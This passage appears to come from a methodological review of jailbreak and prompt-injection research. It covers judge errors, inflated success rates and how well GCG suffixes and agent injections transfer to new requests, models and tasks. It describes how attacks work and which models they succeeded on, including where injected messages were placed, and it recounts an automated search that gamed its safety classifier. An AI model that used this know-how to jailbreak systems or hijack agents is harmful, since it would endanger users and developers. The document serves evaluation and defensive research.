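Here B is the beta function, which most statistics software includes. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average chance of success is 1%, but most requests are well below that and a few are far above it. The formula gives a best-of-392 rate of about 31%, compared with 98% if every request had a chance of exactly 1%. To estimate a and b, a team needs several attempts on each request. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, 100 attempts can be enough to predict the success rate for 1,000.

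Success rates vary as much between attack texts as they do between requests. Freenor and colleagues had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o, with a third copy as judge. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, and another group did much better. The average of the 384 rates is the chance that an attack picked at random from the set works on a single try. That average is the same if every attack works 10% of the time or if a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do, but the second set is far more useful to an attacker who can find the good ones.

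Repeated runs also helped a search find better attacks. Freenor and colleagues gave a language model pairs of similar attacks, one stronger and one weaker, and asked it to improve the instructions for the attack writer. The new instructions produced better attacks when the researchers used 50 runs, rather than one, to decide which attack in a pair was stronger. This was one comparison on one target, but the direction of the effect makes sense because luck can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is in a single run.

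### Ten verdicts out of ten

Monteuuis and colleagues proposed counting a jailbreak as a success only if the judge returns ten harmful verdicts out of ten. They tested this rule on four attacks and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. Across 11 combinations, the success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The rate for PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. They concluded that published success rates are systematically inflated.

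The drop doesn't establish that. If a judge calls a response harmful 90% of the time, the response gets ten harmful verdicts out of ten only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, as in the last column of the table above. Judging many such responses once each would give 90% on average, which is the correct rate of harmful verdicts. The ten-out-of-ten rule instead estimates how many responses are almost certain to be judged harmful, so it must give a lower figure whenever the verdict on some responses varies.

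The drop is also weak evidence about whether the attacks would work again, because it came from the judge. The judge was a language model with its own temperature setting, and the drop vanished when Monteuuis and colleagues set it to 0. The target model's temperature was normally 0.5. If the target had written a new response for each verdict, some of the ten responses would have differed, and even a perfectly consistent judge should have passed some and failed others. So the judge was almost certainly reading the same saved response ten times. With the judge's temperature at 1.0, the ten-out-of-ten rate for an attack that works over several turns of conversation was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. This large difference reflects how often the judge gave different verdicts on the same response.

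The size of the experiment is also unclear. The main text mentions 10 prompts, while an appendix gives 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. Rates such as 96%, 80%, 86% and 32% are consistent with 10 prompts and five seeds, since each of the 50 runs would count for 2 percentage points. A rate of 80% on 50 runs has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and more if runs on the same prompt tend to have the same outcome.

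Some of the findings are still useful. The attacks ranked in the same order under the stricter rule. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes no extra effort and removes a source of noise that papers rarely report. When the search required ten harmful verdicts before accepting a prompt, the final ten-out-of-ten rate was 12 to 30 points higher than when it required only one. A search that stops at the first harmful verdict evidently collects many borderline responses. A judge at temperature 0 will give the same verdict on such a response every time, but that verdict can still be wrong.

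### How a judge's errors change the score

The formula for an imperfect judge, given earlier, combines the true success rate α with the share of real successes that the judge recognises (its true positive rate, TPR) and the share of failures that it wrongly counts (its false positive rate, FPR):

observed ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge might recognise 90% of real successes and wrongly count 10% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 5%, the judge would correctly count 4.5% of all responses as successes and wrongly count another 9.5%. The measured success rate would be 14%, and only about a third of the counted successes would be real. If the attack never worked, the measured rate would still be 10%.

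A team that knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%. The answer is sensitive to small mistakes, though. If the team believed the false positive rate was 8% rather than 10%, it would calculate a true rate of 7.3%.

Several studies make a simpler correction by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured the precision of four judges on 596 responses labelled by human annotators. The purpose-built HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% and found 97.4% of the harmful responses. The other three judges, general-purpose models prompted to grade the responses, had a precision of 81% to 94% but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

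Multiplying the reported success rate by precision removes the false successes but does not correct for the missed ones. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the general-purpose models, had a precision of 94% but found only 17% of the harmful responses, so its reported rate would be less than a fifth of the true one. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better ones might have helped.

Precision also depends on how often the attack works, so precision measured on one dataset may not apply to another. Gao's results imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful and that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, the classifier would report a success rate of about 20% for an attack whose true rate was 5%, and its precision would be only 24%. Multiplying the reported rate by Gao's precision of 83.5% would give a corrected rate of about 17%, more than three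 times the true rate.

It is safest to measure the judge's precision on the attack's own results. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), one combination of attack and target produced only 65 responses that the judge counted as successes, few enough for people to read them all. After this review, the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%. Nobody checked the responses that the judge had rejected, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

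### Easy and hard responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most negative assessment of judges. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses to five kinds of attack and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

That result applies to hard cases. To save effort, the researchers had people label only the responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the flagged responses were really harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also says that labels became rarer from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end. If so, nearly four in five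 of the flagged responses were false alarms.

The eight judges in Wan and colleagues' study all rejected 918 of the 1,040 human-labelled responses and all accepted another 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator had found. A judge can therefore classify the great majority of responses correctly and still report a badly wrong success rate, because when attacks rarely work, the rate depends on a small number of disputed responses.

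A vote among several judges doesn't reliably fix this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. When all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining one usually did too. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on such responses.

### How a search exploits the judge

More attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K responses is 1 − 0.99^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is 39.5% for 50 responses. For 392 responses it is 98%, even if the model refused every time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a judge that misreads one response will tend to misread others like it. Still, they show that accuracy on single responses is not enough to validate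 a judge for best-of-K scores.

A search that learns from its results can do worse than collect chance successes, because it goes on to produce variations of whatever attacks the judge wrongly scored as successful.

This happened during the development of Rainbow Teaming, an automated system for finding varied attacks. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its developers, described the episode in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about AI systems that found unexpected solutions. Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of different kinds of attacks, creates variations on them, and replaces an old entry when a new one scores higher. At first, an attack's score was a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's response was unsafe.

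The search found attacks that worked on the target, but it also "ended up jailbreaking the evaluator", as Samvelyan put it. Some prompts were so unlike ordinary text that they confused both the target and the classifier, which began to mark safe responses as unsafe. The search then favoured those prompts and filled the archive with attacks that didn't work.

The developers later replaced the score with a comparison. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this version, in which a large language model compares the target's responses to two prompts and judges which is more unsafe. Samvelyan found this harder to exploit, though Dharna and colleagues give no figures. The developers also measured the final success rate with GPT-4 and with Llama Guard, and the search did not directly maximise either measure. The search and the final measurement were still not fully separate, because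 Llama Guard's scores influenced which kinds of attack the system worked on next.

Published comparisons sometimes use the same model as both the search judge J₀ and the final judge J. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack, helped choose among the results of another attack, and was one of the three final judges. Under Qwen3-30B, the persuasion attack had the highest average success rate of the eight attacks, at 52.7%, but its rate was only 6.7% under a separate classifier. The gap may just reflect different standards, but the researchers say they can't rule out an effect of the shared model.

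False positives can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The Best-of-N search stops as soon as the classifier flags a response as a success. If a person later decides that the response was harmless, the request counts as a failure, even though a later attempt might have worked. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* gives this as the reason success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 stopped rising after many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, a set of five will include at least one 83% of the time.

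### What counts as a success

Some disagreements between judges come from different standards rather than errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Under a simple judge that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack had a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, using written criteria for how specific and convincing an answer is, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the responses from the model Vicuna and found that 31 neither refused the request nor helped with it, but only translated it back into English.

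Neither kind of judge is always stricter. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used as their third judge scored the translation attack at 62.7%, far higher than Qwen3-30B did. But it counted no successes for the story-based attack, which Qwen3-30B scored at 37.3%.

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 18 left it to the judging model. The main choice is whether success means the model did what the request asked or its answer could plausibly hurt someone. In one of their tests, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as parody.

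Wan and colleagues' standard for their own labels depended on the request. Instructions for weapons or hacking counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. The judge that matched these labels most closely was a language model that was given written criteria and answered yes or no. The labels came from one person, so they are a reference point that could be wrong.

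Judges that grade on a scale also need a cutoff for success. One of the judges rated each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. A team that picked its cutoff after seeing the results could have reported either figure from the same ratings.

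## Do jailbreaks work on requests and models they were not found on?

Jailbreaks often keep most of their success rate on new requests, especially if the search covered many requests at once. Success on new models is much harder to predict. Some attacks fail completely on another model, while others work about as well there as on the model used in the search.

### New requests

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on held-out requests. They introduced GCG, the search method mentioned earlier, which looks for a suffix, a string of characters added to the end of a request that usually looks like gibberish. They used GCG to search for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 others. On the open model Vicuna-7B, the suffix succeeded on 100% of the search requests and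 98% of the new ones. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 88% and 84%. For three older search methods, the rates on the two sets differed by at most 2 points.

The test was too small to measure such gaps precisely. With 25 search requests and 100 new ones, the 4-point drop on Llama 2 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true drop could be anything from zero to nearly 20 points. The new requests were also fairly similar to the old ones. Both sets came from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues designed for the same paper. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out that 25 of the benchmark's requests contain the word "bomb".

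Still, there are two reasons to expect a small drop from this kind of search. GCG looks for suffixes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, measured over all the search requests together, rather than selecting them by their measured success rate. The suffix is also only 20 tokens (words or word fragments) long, which leaves little room to tailor it to each of 25 requests.

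Suffixes made for individual requests can succeed less often than a general suffix does on new requests. Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests on Llama 2 and succeeded on 56% of them. The general suffix succeeded on 84% of requests that were not used to find it.

### Suffixes found on a single request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a single AdvBench request for each search. They added every suffix to each of 741 harmful requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

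The average success rate on new requests depended heavily on the model. In a separate experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 30 suffixes per model, each found on a single request. The average suffix worked on 35% of new requests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11% on Gemma 2 and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are probably well below the suffixes' success rates on the requests they were found on, but the paper doesn't report those.

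Anyone who wants a general attack could take the best of the 1,200 suffixes, but the 741 requests would then become search cases, and the winner's score on them would be a discovery-time score. The shrinkage formula given earlier estimates how much of that score might be luck. Suppose the suffixes have an average true rate of 11%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the winner scores 60%. With 741 independent requests, the noise variance is 0.11 × 0.89 / 741, or about 0.00013, so λ is about 0.99 and the winner's expected true rate is less than 1 point below its score.

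But harmful requests in these collections often resemble each other. If the 741 requests carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the noise variance would be about 0.002, λ would be about 0.84, and the winner's expected true rate would be about 52%. Running the suffix again on the same requests would not reveal the difference. A confirmation test therefore needs new requests, preferably from another source, and should include only the suffix already chosen.

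The same problem affects one of Ben-Tov and colleagues' own comparisons. They modified GCG to find more general suffixes, ran it on ten requests separately, and tested whether any of the ten suffixes beat a single suffix found by ordinary GCG on all ten requests together. On Gemma 2, at least one suffix did in two of three runs, but only 6% of the suffixes won overall. An attacker would need to know which suffix to pick, but the comparison identified the winners from their test scores.

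Searching on more requests doesn't always produce a more general suffix. With ordinary GCG, about a third of the single-request suffixes on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 beat the suffix found on ten requests, though none did on Gemma 2.

### Why a suffix can work on unrelated requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced much of this generality to one mechanism. Just before a chat model starts its answer, it processes a few fixed marker tokens, which take in information from the user's message. A successful GCG suffix dominates what these tokens take in and crowds out the harmful request. The more general suffixes did this more strongly, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. They used 10 requests to find the layer where the correlation was highest, then got similar values on 20 others, so the figure doesn't depend on picking the best layer for the first 10.

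They also tested the mechanism by weakening the strongest 1% of the signals from the user's text to the marker tokens. On a set of attacks with a 60% success rate, this reduced the rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. If a suffix works by drowning out the request, it makes sense that the request's topic often matters little.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. On each of four open models, the researchers found 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. On most of the models, the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the model's internal state away from a direction associated with refusal. Similarity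 in meaning between the original and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

Similarity between requests still matters in a held-out test. On Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 2 7B, the odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation of similarity, measured inside the model. A test set full of near-duplicates could therefore overstate the success rate, even if a suffix can work on requests that don't resemble each other.

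### Results across request collections

Tests on several collections of requests also suggest that suffixes meant to be general do not lose much of their success on new requests. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a variant of GCG that makes refusal phrases less likely as well as making agreement more likely. They searched for suffixes using requests from either AdvBench or JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, then tested them on the other collection and on a third, MaliciousInstruct, which they used only for testing. When they plotted each suffix's success rates on two collections, the points clustered around the line where the rates are equal, though the scatter was wider for MaliciousInstruct.

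In tests on five models, suffixes found on AdvBench worked about as well or better, on average, on two other sets of requests. Judged by the HarmBench classifier, the new attack had an average success rate of 67% on AdvBench, 68% on JailbreakBench and 74% on MaliciousInstruct. For ordinary GCG, the averages were 55%, 52% and 55%. Results for individual models varied more. From AdvBench to MaliciousInstruct, the GCG rate fell from 59% to 34% on Llama 3 8B but rose from 56% to 88% on Gemma 2 9B.

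These averages show no general loss on new collections, but they don't measure it exactly. One collection may be easier than another, which could hide a drop. The AdvBench rates may also mix requests used in the search with others from the same collection.

A more recent attack provides a better check on difficulty. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* introduced Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains a language model to write attacks. The researchers split the 100 JailbreakBench requests into 60 for training and 40 for testing, with the same mix of topics in each group. They trained a separate attacker against each target, some of which had extra safety training or a detector that blocked harmful answers. The attacker got up to 512 attempts per request and needed only one success.

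Averaged over eight targets, IHO succeeded on 64% of the training requests and 70% of the held-out ones. The researchers suggest that the held-out requests were slightly easier, since other attacks also did better on them. Those attacks can serve as a control because they had not trained on the 60 training requests. Their average success rates were 0 to 4 points higher on the held-out requests, and the untrained version of IHO scored about 36% on both sets. After allowing for difficulty, the results still show no sign of a drop, though the 40 held-out requests are too few to rule out a modest one.

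This result applies to the attacker rather than to a fixed attack text, because IHO writes new prompts for each held-out request and keeps trying until one works. Some searching therefore continues during the test. The test also used the same judge that had guided the training, so the comparison can't detect a search that exploits the judge's errors.

The choice of cutoff mattered too. The judge gave scores from 0 to 1, and the averages above count only scores over 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.5, nearly every IHO rate was 100% on both sets, so almost no drop between them could show.

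### New models

Results are much more mixed for transfer, meaning success on a model that the search did not use. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The better of two suffixes succeeded on 34.3% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the plain requests. It succeeded on 2.6% of requests on Claude 1 and none on Claude 2. Both the requests and the models were new, but success fell only slightly on new requests in their single-model tests, which suggests that most of the loss came from changing models.

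Their best-known transfer rates are higher because the researchers allowed more attempts per request. The rate on GPT-3.5 was 86.6%, counting a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, a Google model, they also checked eight responses for each prompt. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them worked. This shows what a person could do with a little time, but it used the test requests to find new jailbreaks, so they no longer tested the ones already found.

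Suffixes can overfit to the source models as the search continues. In one run on four models, transfer to other models improved through roughly the first half of the search, then declined. The suffix that scores best on the source models is therefore not necessarily the best one to use on other models.

To isolate the effect of changing the model, Meade and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on new models with the same 25 requests used to find them. They had found the suffixes on combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, and they measured the gain over sending each request without a suffix. The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Some suffixes transferred to other models, such as MPT-7B, but no combination of source models produced suffixes that transferred consistently across the 13 open models in the study.

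Suffixes found on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B did not transfer reliably even to the other. The search was also unreliable on these models. Three suffixes found on Llama 2 13B increased the share of requests that got harmful answers from it by only 4 percentage points on average. When the search used both models together, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers from either.

That looks very different from the 88% that Zou and colleagues reported on Llama 2 7B, but their figure came from a single suffix and a different judge. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results and don't dispute that good suffixes exist, but they object to the claim that GCG finds them reliably. The method's success rate should include failed searches, and the best suffix needs a fresh test to measure its own rate.

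Zhou and colleagues found that suffixes developed on Llama succeeded on GPT-3.5 50% of the time on average, while the best one succeeded 95% of the time. For suffixes developed on Vicuna, the average was 60% and the best was 93%. The best scores are the most susceptible to the winner's curse.

Even the averages depended on the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues left out GPT-3.5's default prompt, a short instruction telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and transfer fell to zero when they included it.

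### Which models attacks transfer between

Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 3B than in the other direction. Llama was the harder of the two to jailbreak. A search on a more resistant model may have to find suffixes strong enough to work on less resistant models too.

IHO's attackers transferred well between models that were about equally resistant, but did worse when the difference was large. Attackers trained on weak models were ineffective against strong ones, and those trained on strong models lost some of their success on weak ones. The researchers think the attackers trained on strong models had learned to get around defences that the weaker models didn't have.

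In one case, an attacker trained on a different model did better than one trained on the target. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with its own content filter, an attacker trained on Qwen2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts. An attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0%. If these rates are for the 40 held-out requests, as their values suggest, the difference is only three requests and could easily be luck. The Qwen-trained attacker's high success rate is still good evidence that training on the final target isn't always necessary.

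Selecting prompts that work on several models can also improve transfer. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark designed to work on models not used to construct it. The researchers ran existing attacks on four development models, using 200 requests, and ranked the resulting prompts by how many of the four models they jailbroke. The top 500 prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the same pool.

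Part of that improvement came from dropping difficult requests. The top 500 prompts covered 77.5% of the 200 original requests, while the random selection covered 95%. On the average test model, the two selections succeeded at least once on almost the same share of the 200 requests, 66.9% and 66.7%. Another selection method took prompts for each request in turn, which covered all 200. Its success rate was lower, at 73.3%, but it succeeded at least once on 85.4% of the requests.

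The gap between 73.3% and 53.1% is therefore better evidence that selecting on several models helps. The requests were the same throughout, so none of these rates measures success on new requests.

In a wider test, the jailbreak prompts succeeded more often on 10 of 13 new models than on the average development model. The development models included Llama 2 7B, which refuses unusually often, so the difference partly reflects how resistant the two groups of models were and doesn't show that the prompts became more effective on new models.

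Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the prompts worked better on models related to the development models. When they removed the Llama models from development and rebuilt the benchmark, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rates on two larger Gemma models by less than 2 points. But the success rate was only 7% on a version of Llama 3 8B specially trained against jailbreaks, even though the prompts were selected using smaller models and ordinary versions from the same family.

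### Later versions of a model

A developer can patch a model against particular attack texts, while the method that produced them may still find new ones. Testing the saved texts on the newer model measures whether the original attacks still work. Running the method again starts a new search, so its success rate on the newer model is again a discovery-time rate unless researchers test the successful attacks separately.

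The success rate of the saved attacks on OpenAI's GPT models described earlier fell to about 5%, which is direct evidence that old attack texts can stop working. Results for suffix attacks on GPT-4 also suggest this. Zou and colleagues succeeded in 2023, but Meade and colleagues later saw little transfer to GPT-4, and Zhou and colleagues got none to the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini families. The later studies used new suffixes and different judges, however, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline came from changes to the models.

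*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 old jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell on newer models. Jailbreaks also had low success rates on some smaller models, because these models couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave confused or irrelevant answers. A low rate on an old, small model can therefore reflect weak abilities rather than good defences.

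Newer models are not always harder to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on two kinds of attack. The success rate per attempt was 2.72% on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was largest for a persuasion attack that got no feedback from the target, which succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Old methods can also remain effective across many models. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), 20 of 30 rebuilt attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of ten models.

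### Search-time and held-out rates

The table separates tests on new requests from tests on new models. "Missing" means there is no matching search-time rate, so the size of the drop is unknown. Rates can be compared only within a row, if at all, because the studies used different judges and numbers of attempts.

| What was held out | Source | Attack | Search-time rate | Held-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
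| 100 requests | Zou and colleagues | One GCG suffix on Vicuna-7B | 100% | 98% |
| 100 requests | Zou and colleagues | One GCG suffix on Llama 2 7B | 88% | 84% |
| Nearly all of 741 requests | Ben-Tov and colleagues | 1,200 single-request suffixes on Gemma 2 2B | Missing | Mostly above 2%; 20% to 60% for the strongest |
| Two request collections | Zhou and colleagues | Refusal-suppressing suffixes, average of five models | 67% on the source collection | 68% and 74% |
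| 40 requests | *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* | IHO, average of eight targets, best of 512 | 64% | 70% |
| Models only | Meade and colleagues | GCG suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco | Missing | No gain over plain requests on three models; some gain on others |
| Ten models only | Zhang and colleagues | 500 prompts selected on four models | Missing | 81.8% |
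| 388 requests and the models | Zou and colleagues | Better of two GCG suffixes from Vicuna | Missing | 34.3% on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4, 0% on Claude 2 |
| Requests and the model | *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* | IHO trained on Qwen2.5 32B, tested on GLM-5.3-Flash | 88%, best of 512 | 92.5%, best of 128 |

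## Do attacks on agents work on new tasks?

Attacks on agents often keep most of their success rate when only the user's task changes. They are less reliable when the domain changes, for example from office email to travel bookings, and some fail almost completely on models from another developer. Results also depend on whether the attacker reuses a fixed text or has a model write a new message for each task.

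### What an attack can be fitted to

A planted message has to suit more of its setting than a jailbreak, which only has to suit a request and a model. Suppose a user asks an agent for an event's guest list, and an attacker has hidden a message in the calendar entry telling the agent to send an email. The message might work because it mentions the guest list. Its success might also depend on the attacker's goal, since an agent that readily sends a short email may be less likely to delete a file. The agent needs an email tool, and the message has to supply a recipient and subject that the tool accepts. The message also has to fit the text around it, and it may exploit behavior that the agent shows only in office work or that is specific to one model.

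Small changes that tailor an attack's wording to the task can make it succeed much more often. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents on copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. For two of the tasks, they rewrote up to 20% of each message so that it referred to what the user wanted, such as the details of an event instead of "the content". Over 35 messages and six models, the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. They describe these two tasks as the most vulnerable in the benchmark, but the success rates before tailoring were far below the benchmark's 25% average, so it is unclear how they chose the tasks.

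Placement had an even larger effect. On the copy of LinkedIn, when the user did not say where to look, messages in a person's "About" section worked 52% of the time on three open models, compared with 4% for messages in a random post in the feed.

### New tasks and a new domain

Hofer and colleagues ran their tests in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the team chat service Slack. They picked five user tasks and four attacker's goals from each domain and combined them into 80 pairs. To find universal attacks, they searched on 18 pairs, made from three user tasks and two goals in each domain except travel. The search produced wording to put around the attacker's goal, so the same text could be used with any goal. They ran the search four times with different random seeds, then tested each resulting attack six times on every pair.

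The training tasks seem to have come from the same set as the 80 test pairs. If all of them did, the test pairs divide up like this:

| What the search had already used | Test pairs |
|---|---|
| Both the user's task and the attacker's goal | 18 |
| Only one of the two | 30 |
| Neither, but other tasks from the same domain | 12 |
| Nothing from the domain (travel) | 20 |

When a language model wrote the candidate messages, attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded almost as often on the last group as on the first. The success rate on travel tasks averaged about 21% across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 and was 0% on GPT-5, which implies about 42% on Qwen3-4B. Stating the attacker's goal directly almost never worked on travel tasks, so the wording found in the other three domains helped there too.

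The overall success rate on Qwen3-4B was 45.2%, but that figure includes the training pairs, so it is not a held-out rate. Including them probably raises the rate only slightly. If the 18 training pairs had a success rate of 55%, for example, the other 62 would average about 42%.

Against GPT-5, by contrast, the attacks did at least as well on new combinations of task and goal within the three training domains, but they never worked on travel. This is unlikely to be luck. At least one attack worked on 24 of the 80 pairs (30%), and all 24 were among the 60 pairs in the training domains (40%). If the 20 travel pairs were equally vulnerable, the chance of no attack working on any of them would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. The true chance is higher because pairs that share a task are not independent, but it is probably still small.

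Hofer and colleagues conclude that the attacks had overfitted to the training domains, but GPT-5 might just be harder to attack when it is booking travel. Attacks developed on travel tasks would distinguish these explanations, because they should work if the original attacks had overfitted and fail if GPT-5 is more resistant in that domain. The single-task experiments included such attacks, but the paper breaks down the results by domain only for Qwen3-4B.

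Attacks on GPT-5 may depend more on the domain than attacks on Qwen3-4B, because the messages that worked on GPT-5 tended to look like part of the job, such as payment details on a bill the user had asked it to read. The claims of authority that often worked on Qwen3-4B can be much the same in a bank as in a travel agency.

Attacks found by GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, generalised less well. Its universal attacks had an overall success rate of 24.1% on Qwen3-4B, and this rate fell more as the test pairs differed more from the training pairs.

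Knowing the exact task gave the attacker little advantage. Single-task attacks written by a language model succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 4.5% on GPT-5, compared with 45.2% and 4.7% for universal attacks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over many tasks helps the program get past dead ends. The judge's errors may also have contributed, since only 52.3% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real. A single false success can stop a search on one pair, but it has less effect on a search over 18 pairs, which averages many verdicts.

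However, the universal search, which looked for wording that worked across tasks, depended more on the attacker's ability than the single-task search did. When GPT-5-mini wrote the messages instead of GPT-5, the single-task rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, while the universal rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the government test described earlier, the strongest new attack also worked on new tasks within one domain, with a success rate of 81%. If the team identified that attack by its test score, the winner's curse makes this figure slightly too high, but that could hardly explain the gap between 81% and the best older attack's 11%.

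CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, which means that about a fifth of cases never succeeded. That would be practically impossible if every case had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, so some combinations of task and goal must have had much less than a 57% chance.

### Two tests that started from banking tasks

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduced AutoInject, which trains a small language model to write text that is added to a plain statement of the attacker's goal. Most of the paper's results come from searching for attacks on the same cases used to test them. For each pair of user task and attacker goal, AutoInject gets up to 260 tries and stops early if the attack works and the agent also completes the user's task. It succeeded on 58.0% of AgentDojo pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano.

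These attacks seemed to make the agents better at completing the users' tasks. GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of them under attack, compared with 80.4% without one. On banking tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 75.0% to 98.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training, which rewarded attacks that left the user's task intact. Selection probably contributes too, since a search with up to 260 tries can keep a run in which the agent happened to do everything right. When the researchers reused finished attack texts on eight pairs from all four domains, GPT-5-nano completed only 40.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 75.0% without an attack.

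The reused texts came from searches against GPT-5-nano on five banking tasks, which the researchers had chosen for their high success rates. They tried these texts with one fixed goal on all 16 banking user tasks, and also on the eight pairs from all four domains.

| Target model | 16 banking tasks, one goal | Eight pairs, four domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
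| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

The attacks did better on the wider set with every model, even though most of that set came from domains outside the search. Leaving the domain can't have made the attacks stronger, so the eight pairs must have been easier, perhaps because they had different goals. Each pair also accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate. The table shows that the texts can work on new tasks and models, but not how much their success rate fell, because there is no search-time rate on tasks of similar difficulty.

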